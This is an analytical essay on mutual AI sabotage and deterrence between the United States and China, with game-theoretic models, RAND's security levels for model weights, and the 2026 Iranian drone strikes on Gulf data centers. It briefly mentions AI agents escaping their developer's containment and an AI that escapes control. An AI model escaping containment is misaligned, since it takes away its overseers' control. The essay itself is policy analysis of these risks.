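In *Military strikes on China's data centers*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." It pointed out that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and suggested that Stokes's ideas could become official policy in the same way.

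A think tank can't make threats for a government, but the reaction to the report suggests how China might interpret a real threat. Global Times treated the report as the latest step in an American campaign to contain Chinese technology, and warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be next. Nothing in the commentary suggests that China could make itself safe by stopping short of AGI. If Chinese leaders think the same way, an American threat would lack the assurance that Schelling considered essential, that a target who complies will be spared. But the newspaper writes to influence its readers, so its commentary is only weak evidence of what those leaders believe.

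### Delaney's three premises

Delaney has put numbers on the more familiar case, in which the United States leads and China attacks. He breaks the argument into three premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
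3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a 25 percent chance that the whole sequence happens.

Delaney's main doubt about the first premise is that the Chinese establishment may not take speculation about decisive advantages seriously. Influential people in China appear more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will scale up to superintelligence. On the second premise, he thinks the strategic logic favors an attack, but leaders may find it hard to order one. They might fear retaliation, or trust their ability to steal American models and catch up. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

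He expects the United States to back down, if it comes to that, because the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But American hawks might see negotiation as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

The same credences imply a 30 percent chance that China never expects to be disempowered, a 28 percent chance that it does but fails to mount an effective attack, and a 17 percent chance that it attacks and the United States refuses to back down. So for every three cases in which sabotage makes the United States yield, there are two in which it leads to a confrontation with no agreed way out.

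The 25 percent figure is also more a measure of compellence than of deterrence, because China has already attacked by the time the United States yields. If deterrence worked perfectly, the United States would never race and China would have nothing to sabotage. Delaney acknowledges that if the American government expected to be attacked and then give in, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

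### Whether the premises are independent

Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, but he doesn't need them to be. He can multiply their probabilities as long as each one takes the earlier premises as given. It is hard, though, to ensure that the last 60 percent is the chance that the United States backs down once China has chosen to attack, rather than its chance of backing down in general.

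The chance that the United States would back down if attacked could differ a lot from the chance that it backs down after an attack that actually happens, because China will try to predict the American response. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. China judges this fairly well, and attacks 80 percent of the time when the United States would back down but only 30 percent of the time when it wouldn't. China still attacks 60 percent of the time overall (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). But the United States now backs down after 80 percent of the attacks, and the chance of the whole sequence rises to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent.

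The connection could also run the other way, because China has the most reason to attack when superintelligence looks close and decisive, which is also when the United States has the most reason to keep going. If China attacks 40 percent of the time when the United States would back down and 90 percent of the time when it wouldn't, it again attacks 60 percent of the time overall. But the United States then backs down after only 40 percent of attacks, so the chance of the whole sequence falls to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent.

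The attack rates in these examples are invented, but both examples leave Delaney's credences unchanged and still change his answer by a third. I would not be surprised by either result, and a planner shouldn't be either.

### Stopping costs about as much as being sabotaged

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND critics Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr as arguing that a state loses its AI program whether it halts or is sabotaged. Taken literally, this objection is very strong, because a state that halts is certain to lose its program, while a state that races loses it only if the sabotage works. Racing is then the better choice unless sabotage is certain to succeed. The threat can deter only if halting lets the state keep something, or if an attack would do it harm beyond the loss of the program.

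Halting saves money and frees the state's chips for other uses, but these benefits are small compared with a chance at world dominance. Halting might also persuade the rival to halt, which a state that keeps racing can't expect. The larger difference between halting and racing is probably the danger that an attack leads to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would slow even a determined state. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected the full series of escalating responses. The second argument answers the objection more directly, because a state facing escalation risks losing more than its program.

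The RAND paper also calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage is self-defense. If the leader sees sabotage as aggression, it is more likely to retaliate.

### A model of who attacks and who yields

A simple model with invented figures can illustrate how the risk of war affects both sides' choices. The leader has a 20 percent chance of achieving dominance if nobody interferes. The leader would gain 100 from dominance, and the rival would lose 100. An attack stops the project with probability *S*. It also carries a 5 percent chance of starting a war in which each side would lose 150, so the expected loss from war is 7.5 each.

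If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose 20. An attack prevents 20*S* of that loss and costs 7.5, so the rival attacks if

20*S* > 7.5, or *S* > 0.375.

If the leader holds back, it gets nothing. If it races and expects an attack, it still has 20(1 − *S*) to gain, minus the 7.5. It therefore keeps racing while

20(1 − *S*) > 7.5, or *S* < 0.625.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | What the rival does | What the leader does | Result |
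|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Leaves the project alone | Races | An undisturbed race |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | Attacks | Races anyway | Sabotage and a risk of war |
| Above 0.625 | Would attack | Holds back | Deterrence |

When *S* is between 0.375 and 0.625, the threat is credible but doesn't deter the leader. If better hacking raised *S* from 0.3 to 0.5, the rival would attack instead of leaving the race undisturbed, and the leader would hold back only if *S* rose above 0.625. Stuxnet's record suggests that *S* may be low if success means lasting damage.

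Both sides would do better to make a deal. At *S* = 0.5, the leader expects to gain 2.5 by racing and the rival expects to lose 17.5. If the rival instead gave the leader concessions worth 10 to stop, each side would be 7.5 better off. But the leader would have to trust the rival to keep making them, and the rival would have to trust the leader not to resume in secret.

### Changing the risk of war

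The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the chance that an attack leads to war.

| Chance of war | Expected cost to each side | Attacks occur when *S* is between | Leader holds back when *S* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.075 and 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 2% | 3 | 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 6.7% | 10 | No values | 0.5 |
| 10% | 15 | No values | 0.75 |
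| 15% | 22.5 | No values | Never |

A lower risk of war makes the rival more willing to attack but the leader less willing to yield. If the risk is only 1 percent, the rival attacks even when the sabotage will probably fail, and the leader races unless it is almost certain to work. At zero risk, the leader races at any *S* below 1, which is the RAND objection. At 10 percent, the leader would yield at a much lower *S*, but the rival attacks only if *S* exceeds 0.75, and at 15 percent the rival never attacks.

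Covert cyberattacks probably belong near the top of the table, because past ones have rarely led to armed conflict. Leaders would find them easy to order, but threatening such attacks would do little to deter a rival.

The leader's chance of dominance also matters. If it rises from 20 to 50 percent while the risk of war stays at 5 percent, attacks occur whenever *S* is between 0.15 and 0.85. As a project gets closer to success, the rival becomes more willing to attack and the leader less willing to stop.

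### From cyberattack to bombing

An attacker could also start with a cyberattack and bomb the data centers if it failed. Suppose a cyberattack works 30 percent of the time with a 1 percent risk of war, and bombing works 90 percent of the time with a 10 percent risk. The leader's chance of dominance is again 20 percent.

A leader that expects only the cyberattack will race, because it expects to gain 14 and lose 1.5. But if the cyberattack fails, the rival will bomb, because it expects to lose 15 by bombing and bombing prevents a loss of 18. A leader that foresees this expects only a 7 percent chance (0.7 × 0.1) of keeping its project. That chance is worth 1.4 to it, against expected war losses of 12, so the threat of bombing makes it hold back.

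If bombing carries more than a 12 percent risk of war, the rival expects to lose more by bombing than it saves, so it stops at the cyberattack and the leader races. Deterrence depends on whether both governments put the risk below 12 percent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. The risk could easily be much higher, since bombing a country's data centers is already an act of war. Global Times mentions American analysts who say such a strike would risk a shooting war between nuclear powers.

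The attacker might decide differently if the rival were close to success. If the rival's chance of dominance were 60 percent, bombing would prevent a loss of 54, and the attacker would accept up to a 36 percent risk of war. A threat to bomb is therefore most believable when the rival is close to success, which Stokes warns may be hard to recognize.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both sides know *S*, but a rival with hidden access may estimate it at 0.8 while the leader estimates it at 0.3. The leader then races and the rival attacks, although the leader would have held back if it had known about the access.

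The rival may also have an AI project of its own. If the leader's staying in the race, even with a damaged project, lowered the rival's chance of dominance by 7.5 percentage points, that benefit would cancel the expected loss from war. The leader would then race at any *S* below 1.

Both governments choose only once in this model. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also begins with a single round, a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it, so both do. Later versions add repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. Repetition generally makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish the other later. But a state that expects to win a decisive advantage may not worry about later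 rounds.

The leader would gain less from racing if it feared losing control of its AI. If it believed that half of its successes would end with an AI that escaped control and a loss of 100, its expected gain from racing would fall to zero, and it would have no reason to race even without a threat of sabotage. Persuading the leader of that danger, if it is real, might therefore work better than improving the sabotage.

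Other countries could intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A bargain between the United States and China would not necessarily satisfy Russia.

The model also considers only the two governments' interests. To judge whether sabotage would be good for everyone, Delaney compares a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and an uninterrupted American race. A slowdown gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe and leads to a future shared by the United States and China. Suppose a safe future is worth 100 whoever leads it, and the chance of reaching one is 50 percent with a slowdown and 30 percent without. If nuclear war is worth −200, sabotage is better only if its chance of causing that war is below 8 percent. That limit would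 be higher for someone who thought safety nearly impossible without a slowdown, and lower for someone who thought nuclear war was worse than −200.

### Restraint by the leader

The leader could instead try to convince its rivals that they would survive if it built AGI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten the survival of other countries even if powerful AI made this easy. They call such a use of AI "trampling." They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other policies, not that it is the best one.

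The promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. Rivals may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against them. In the model, suppose the rival loses 100 only if the leader tramples it, and puts the chance of that at *t*. It attacks if

20*tS* > 7.5.

If *t* falls from 100 to 60 percent, the rival would attack only when *S* is above 0.625, but the leader holds back when *S* is that high, so no attacks occur. If *t* is below 37.5 percent, the rival never attacks, however good its hackers are.

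Lowering *t* is difficult because the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. An American president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, but voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited from it. Foreign governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant United States might not need those dealings. If an aggressive government would gain 60 from trampling its rivals and lose only 10 from breaking a promise, it could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word.

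Patell and Guest also describe a type-shift problem. A government may be sincere today, but its leaders can change their minds or leave office. Rivals may suspect that anyone who gains that much power will become more aggressive.

A stronger approach is to make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Delaney discusses one version in which the rules governing American AI models forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any successor that lacks the same rule. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. Rivals would also need a way to check that the models the military used followed the rule.

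Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power. It becomes more feasible under realistic uncertainty, and it may need to last only until rivals catch up. But a promise of restraint can't reassure anyone who fears that the leader will lose control of its AI. If China led, as in Stokes's scenario, Beijing would have to reassure Washington, which would have the same reasons for doubt.

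A state that has fallen behind can also reduce what it stands to lose, without relying on a rival's promises. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prepare to avoid strategic disaster however AI develops, partly by building ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Mueller was also among those at RAND who doubted that sabotage would deter. In the model, cutting the loss from a rival's dominance from 100 to 60 has the same effect as cutting *t* to 60 percent. But the preparations have to be in place before the rival pulls ahead, and an intelligence recursion could leave little time for them.

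## Securing AI labs against states, and the strikes on Gulf data centers

A state that leads in AI could protect its project instead of giving it up or trying to reassure its rivals. Good security would keep out saboteurs as well as thieves, criminals and stray AI agents. But MAIM depends on cyber sabotage to stop a project without starting a war. A rival that could no longer hack the project might have to choose between letting it succeed and bombing it.

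### RAND's five security levels

People who work on lab security often use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published. It has five levels, based on the attackers that a lab can probably stop from stealing a model's weights:

1. Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers.
2. Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
3. Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and the lab's own disgruntled employees.
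4. Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, which the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year.
5. The most capable states in their top-priority operations, of which there are only a handful.

A lab needs two independent layers of security at level three, four at level four and eight at level five. At level five, it must also keep the model's weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. It must supervise everyone who comes near the weights, and either make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers.

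RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level five, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought level three measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND's scale covers theft but not sabotage, including poisoning training data, so a lab could reach level five and still lose a training run if someone cut its power. But many measures that stop thieves, such as closing off entry points and monitoring employees, also stop saboteurs. The levels therefore give a rough idea of how much access a rival state would still have.

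### Where the labs stand in 2026

Leading developers have not reached level five. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice does not reach it and probably won't before AI automates AI research. A summary of a forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most labs at level two or three. The summary is weak evidence, but OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents in July 2026 suggests that its security was well below level five.

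The forum summary also says that level five could take five years of research and a massive investment. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads IST's task force, said in *Security*, a talk given in May of that year, that the group wanted American labs to have the option of level five within three years. Once the tools exist, the task force wants a lab to be able to deploy them within three to six months of deciding to.

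The task force developed its draft requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), over several months with frontier labs and government partners. The standard says labs must start now to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029, because they can't add it at short notice. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could be before level five security is in place even if both efforts stay on schedule.

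The burden of reaching level five is less clear than the timetable. RAND expects it to require new kinds of data centers, heavy spending on backup protections and tight limits on who can use the weights. The experts argued most about measures that would slow researchers down. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, published by IFP, calls for a national effort to develop the tools. It argues that having them available does not in itself slow AI progress.

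The American government is also moving toward stronger security, which is close to the opposite of keeping AI projects vulnerable. In August 2026, its standards agency, NIST, released draft recommendations for protecting AI data centers. The recommendations follow from the Trump administration's plan for high-security AI data centers, and the law firm Wiley describes them in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

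### The case against fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fortification would fail and that attempting it would be dangerous. Data centers above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction or threaten something unrelated to AI.

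Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument about danger on a comparison with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses. A superpower that could shoot down the other's missiles might have struck first without fearing retaliation. They warn that even rumors of fortified data centers could convince a rival that a state was about to race.

The analogy with missile defense fits buried data centers better than it fits computer security. Missile defenses need large radars and launch sites that satellites can see, and a large underground data center would also be hard to hide during construction. But satellites can't see whether a lab has updated its software or screened its employees. Missile defenses also had little use except against missiles, whereas computer security protects a lab from everyone, including the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues themselves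 want to keep away from model weights. Two governments might be able to enforce a ban on burying data centers, but a ban on good computer security would be reckless to sign, and neither government could verify that the other was complying.

### Two opposite sets of policies

Delaney lists what a government should do if it prefers mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence and what it should do if it prefers the race. The table groups his recommendations by subject.

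| | If mutual sabotage is better | If an American race is better |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Don't pursue level five | Harden data centers in advance |
| Location | Build in remote places, away from critical infrastructure | Invest in training spread over many sites |
| China's beliefs | Make China more aware of the dangers of a race | Convince China that the United States won't crush it |
| Military policy | Prepare plans for stopping a rival's project | Commit to severe retaliation for sabotage |

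He recommends avoiding level five because with weaker security, rivals could see more of a project and hack it more effectively, so they would be less likely to use missiles. Some of his other recommendations make sense either way, such as research on verifying agreements and on keeping AI under human control.

A government that doesn't know which outcome it prefers still has reason to improve lab security now, at least up to the level that stops criminals. Criminals might steal a poorly secured lab's model this year, while overly strong security becomes a problem only if the lab later approaches superintelligence and a rival decides to stop it.

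Wildeford and Delaney describe a combination of hardening, secrecy and a threat of massive retaliation. A reader who defends MAIM in the comments calls the threat of retaliation "effective hardening" because it can protect a data center that has no physical protection. He considers it plausible but destabilizing.

In the model of attacking and yielding, better security combined with the threat of retaliation could let the leader race undisturbed. In that example, a cyberattack worked 30 percent of the time and bombing 90 percent, with a 10 percent risk of war from bombing. If better security cut the cyberattack's chance of success to 5 percent, the rival would no longer launch one, because it would prevent an expected loss of 1 but cause an expected loss of 1.5. Bombing would still prevent a loss of 18 and cause one of 15, so the leader would hold back. If the threat of retaliation then raised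 the risk of war from bombing to 15 percent, bombing would cause an expected loss of 22.5, and the rival would give up.

This only works if both sides estimate the risk the same way. If the leader thinks its threat has raised the risk to 15 percent while the rival still believes it is 10 percent, the leader will race and the rival will bomb.

### Open to one state and closed to everyone else

A lab at RAND's security level four would stop criminals and most state operations, but a leading state could probably still get in if it made the lab a top priority. RAND counted 38 ways of stealing weights and judged that eight were probably feasible only for states. A lab that blocked the other 30 would have roughly the vulnerability that MAIM requires.

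Keeping that balance would be difficult, because the lab would have to improve its defenses as criminals got better AI. States would still have trained spies and access to suppliers, but a deterrent that relied on these would gain little from easier cyber intrusion.

There are also many more criminal gangs than rival superpowers. If 100 gangs each have an independent 1 percent chance of breaking in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A lab also can't choose which states can attack it. If it is vulnerable to a top-priority operation by China, it is probably vulnerable to one by Russia.

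Hendrycks and colleagues also mention the possibility of a joint off-switch. Two governments would each get an agreed way to stop the other's project, and the labs could then keep everyone else out without having to leave flaws in their software. But each government would need proof that its switch still worked and that the other side hadn't moved the project to different computers. Anyone who stole access to the switch could also use it.

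### When only missiles are left

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that cyber sabotage may stop working just when it matters most. A large project with government backing would have much better security than today's labs, and could use many copies of its AI to fix bugs and AI surveillance to catch insider threats. If rivals could no longer sabotage the project covertly, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation."

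They give the example of a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. The state fires a missile at the data center and risks a nuclear war over a mistake. If it had hacked the data center instead, it could have withdrawn once it discovered the mistake, but it can't undo a missile strike.

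This problem can arise even if cyber sabotage fails for only one state. If Russia alone couldn't break into an American project's systems, it might still turn to force. So might a state that could break in but couldn't do enough damage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because they think an uncontrolled race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. Their argument does give governments a reason to reach an agreement while sabotage is still possible, because once a lab is secure, its rivals have less to bargain with, and what they have left is more dangerous to use.

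### Stealing instead of sabotaging

Theft can make sabotage unnecessary because states worry mostly about the gap between themselves and the leader, and stealing the leader's model weights narrows that gap. A state that steals the weights doesn't have to pay for training, and running the model is cheap by comparison. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra.

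Hendrycks and colleagues put stealing model weights on the same rung of their ladder as covert sabotage, and the commenter who defends MAIM calls theft "arguably a type of maiming attack." But theft speeds up the rival instead of slowing the leader. Though either can help prevent one state from dominating another, theft makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI, because a second country then has the dangerous model and may guard it less carefully.

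A rival that relies on theft also has to steal often enough to keep up with the leader. If it steals a new copy every three months, it is never more than three months behind the leader's best model. But if an intelligence recursion makes research ten times faster, the leader can make as much progress between thefts as it used to make in 30 months. Delaney adds that China has fewer chips, so it might fall behind even with the same model. If it had a tenth of the computing power, it could run only a tenth as many copies of the model to do research.

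A lab that reached level five would probably stop the thefts, and a rival that had relied on them would suddenly start to fall further behind. Better security could therefore give the rival a new reason to attack while making the mildest kinds of attack impossible.

Some theft would continue even then. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work from weights to the methods and know-how behind them, and finds 44 ways attackers could obtain these insights. An employee can give some away in a short conversation. According to the full RAND report, insights are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's memories. A rival that learned how a model worked would still need the chips and time to train its own, so stealing insights would narrow the gap more slowly than stealing weights.

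### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In early March 2026, Iran showed that a state could disable data centers with drones. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, Iran attacked the day after the United States and Israel first struck it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that drones directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third drone landed near a data center in Bahrain and damaged it.

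AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders, not drones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. It said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

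AWS divides each region into at least three zones, or separate groups of data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* that the attack significantly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and affected one in Bahrain. The third UAE zone kept working, but the extra traffic strained it. Banking apps and business services in the region went down, though AP found that the disruption was limited compared with past worldwide outages caused by faulty software.

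The first reports suggested a fairly quick recovery, but on September 15, AWS said it could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline, with damage to several zones. In March, AWS had reported damage to only one of them, so either its first assessment was too low or later attacks added to the damage. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) confirms that customers permanently lost data. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and expected to update customers in Bahrain in early 2027.

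The strikes put some facilities out of use for longer than the six months that Delaney requires of successful sabotage, and for much longer than Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment. Physical attacks can cause lasting damage, which has been difficult to do with cyberattacks.

But an AI developer could preserve its data more easily than it could replace a damaged data center. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and those with copies elsewhere could do so. A developer with copies of its checkpoints could also save its progress, but it would have more trouble finding somewhere to continue training, because a large run may need more chips than any other data center has free.

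### Why a training site at home is different

AI data centers would be better targets than the data centers Iran hit. Hindustan Times reports that AI data centers tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit, and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt complex, which would cost at least $250 billion at that price. A few drones that got through could do damage worth many times the price of the drones.

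Striking a site inside the United States or China would be much harder than striking the Gulf data centers, which are within 200 miles of Iran. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. To hit the American interior from China, an attacker would need long-range missiles, bombers or people already in the country. Defenders who saw a long-range missile coming might not know whether it carried a nuclear warhead, and they would have only minutes to decide how to respond.

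The political situation was also different. Iran was already at war when it attacked, so hitting the data centers could not start one. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and Iran didn't say it was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The strikes show that a state will attack data centers during a war, but they are little evidence of whether it would start a war with a nuclear power to attack them.

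The Gulf strikes are a closer precedent for American AI projects abroad. A rival afraid to bomb Texas might be less afraid to bomb an American company's data center in the Gulf. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* predicts that companies will build many AI data centers outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and describes those sites as especially vulnerable. An attacker could tell itself that it was hitting a company's property and not American territory, though the US government might not accept the distinction.

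The strikes seem to have affected where companies want to build. OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant of the UAE complex, but more than six months later it had not signed a lease, and Hindustan Times describes the deal as apparently stalled. Amazon still plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas. The danger of attack may push AI projects into safer countries without making companies build less.

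### Going underground

Officials in the UAE are considering underground data centers and drone defenses. They may also spread the planned complex across the country and use blast-resistant concrete, according to a Reuters report cited by BolNews. These measures could help against drones like those that hit Amazon's sites.

Burying a data center might protect its chips from a superpower but not keep them running. They would still need electricity and cooling, and an attacker could hit the power plants or cooling equipment on the surface. That would stop the training run until repairs were finished, though it would spare the most expensive hardware.

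Time is a bigger obstacle. If an ordinary data center takes two years to build, the estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues implies six to ten years for an underground one. A state in a close race would lose more time waiting for it than it would lose to most sabotage. It could train above ground in the meantime, but its project would then be exposed while rivals could see the bunker being built and guess its purpose. The commenter who defends MAIM suggests that rivals could threaten to attack any large underground data center before it was finished.

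Burying a data center makes more sense for a state that expects a long competition or already has suitable tunnels. Burial could also protect a smaller system that runs trained models, so the state could keep using its AI after an attack even if it could no longer train a better one.

### Spreading out the training

A developer could instead divide a training run among many sites, so that losing one would slow the run without ending it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, chips and distributed training methods to eventually make giant data centers unnecessary. If they are right, MAIM can only delay dangerous projects, because rivals will eventually have no obvious building to threaten.

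The sites would have to be far apart. AWS keeps the zones in a region within 60 miles of each other so that data can move between them quickly, and Iran hit two of the three in the UAE. Greater distances would protect the sites better but slow communication between them, which matters a great deal when thousands of chips are working on the same model.

Distribution also makes hacking easier to attempt, because every site needs staff, equipment and connections to the others. If an intruder has a 5 percent chance of getting into any one site, and the chances are independent, a project with ten sites has about a 40 percent chance of at least one break-in. An intruder at a single site might be able to corrupt the whole run, since the sites have to share their results.

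Level five security might not allow training across distant sites. In the *Open Questions* published with its draft standard, the SL5 Task Force considers requiring labs to move large amounts of data only on physical media such as disks. If engineers can't find a way to secure the network connections, this requirement would severely limit or prevent such training. A state that spread its project across sites to make it harder to bomb would then also make it easier to hack.
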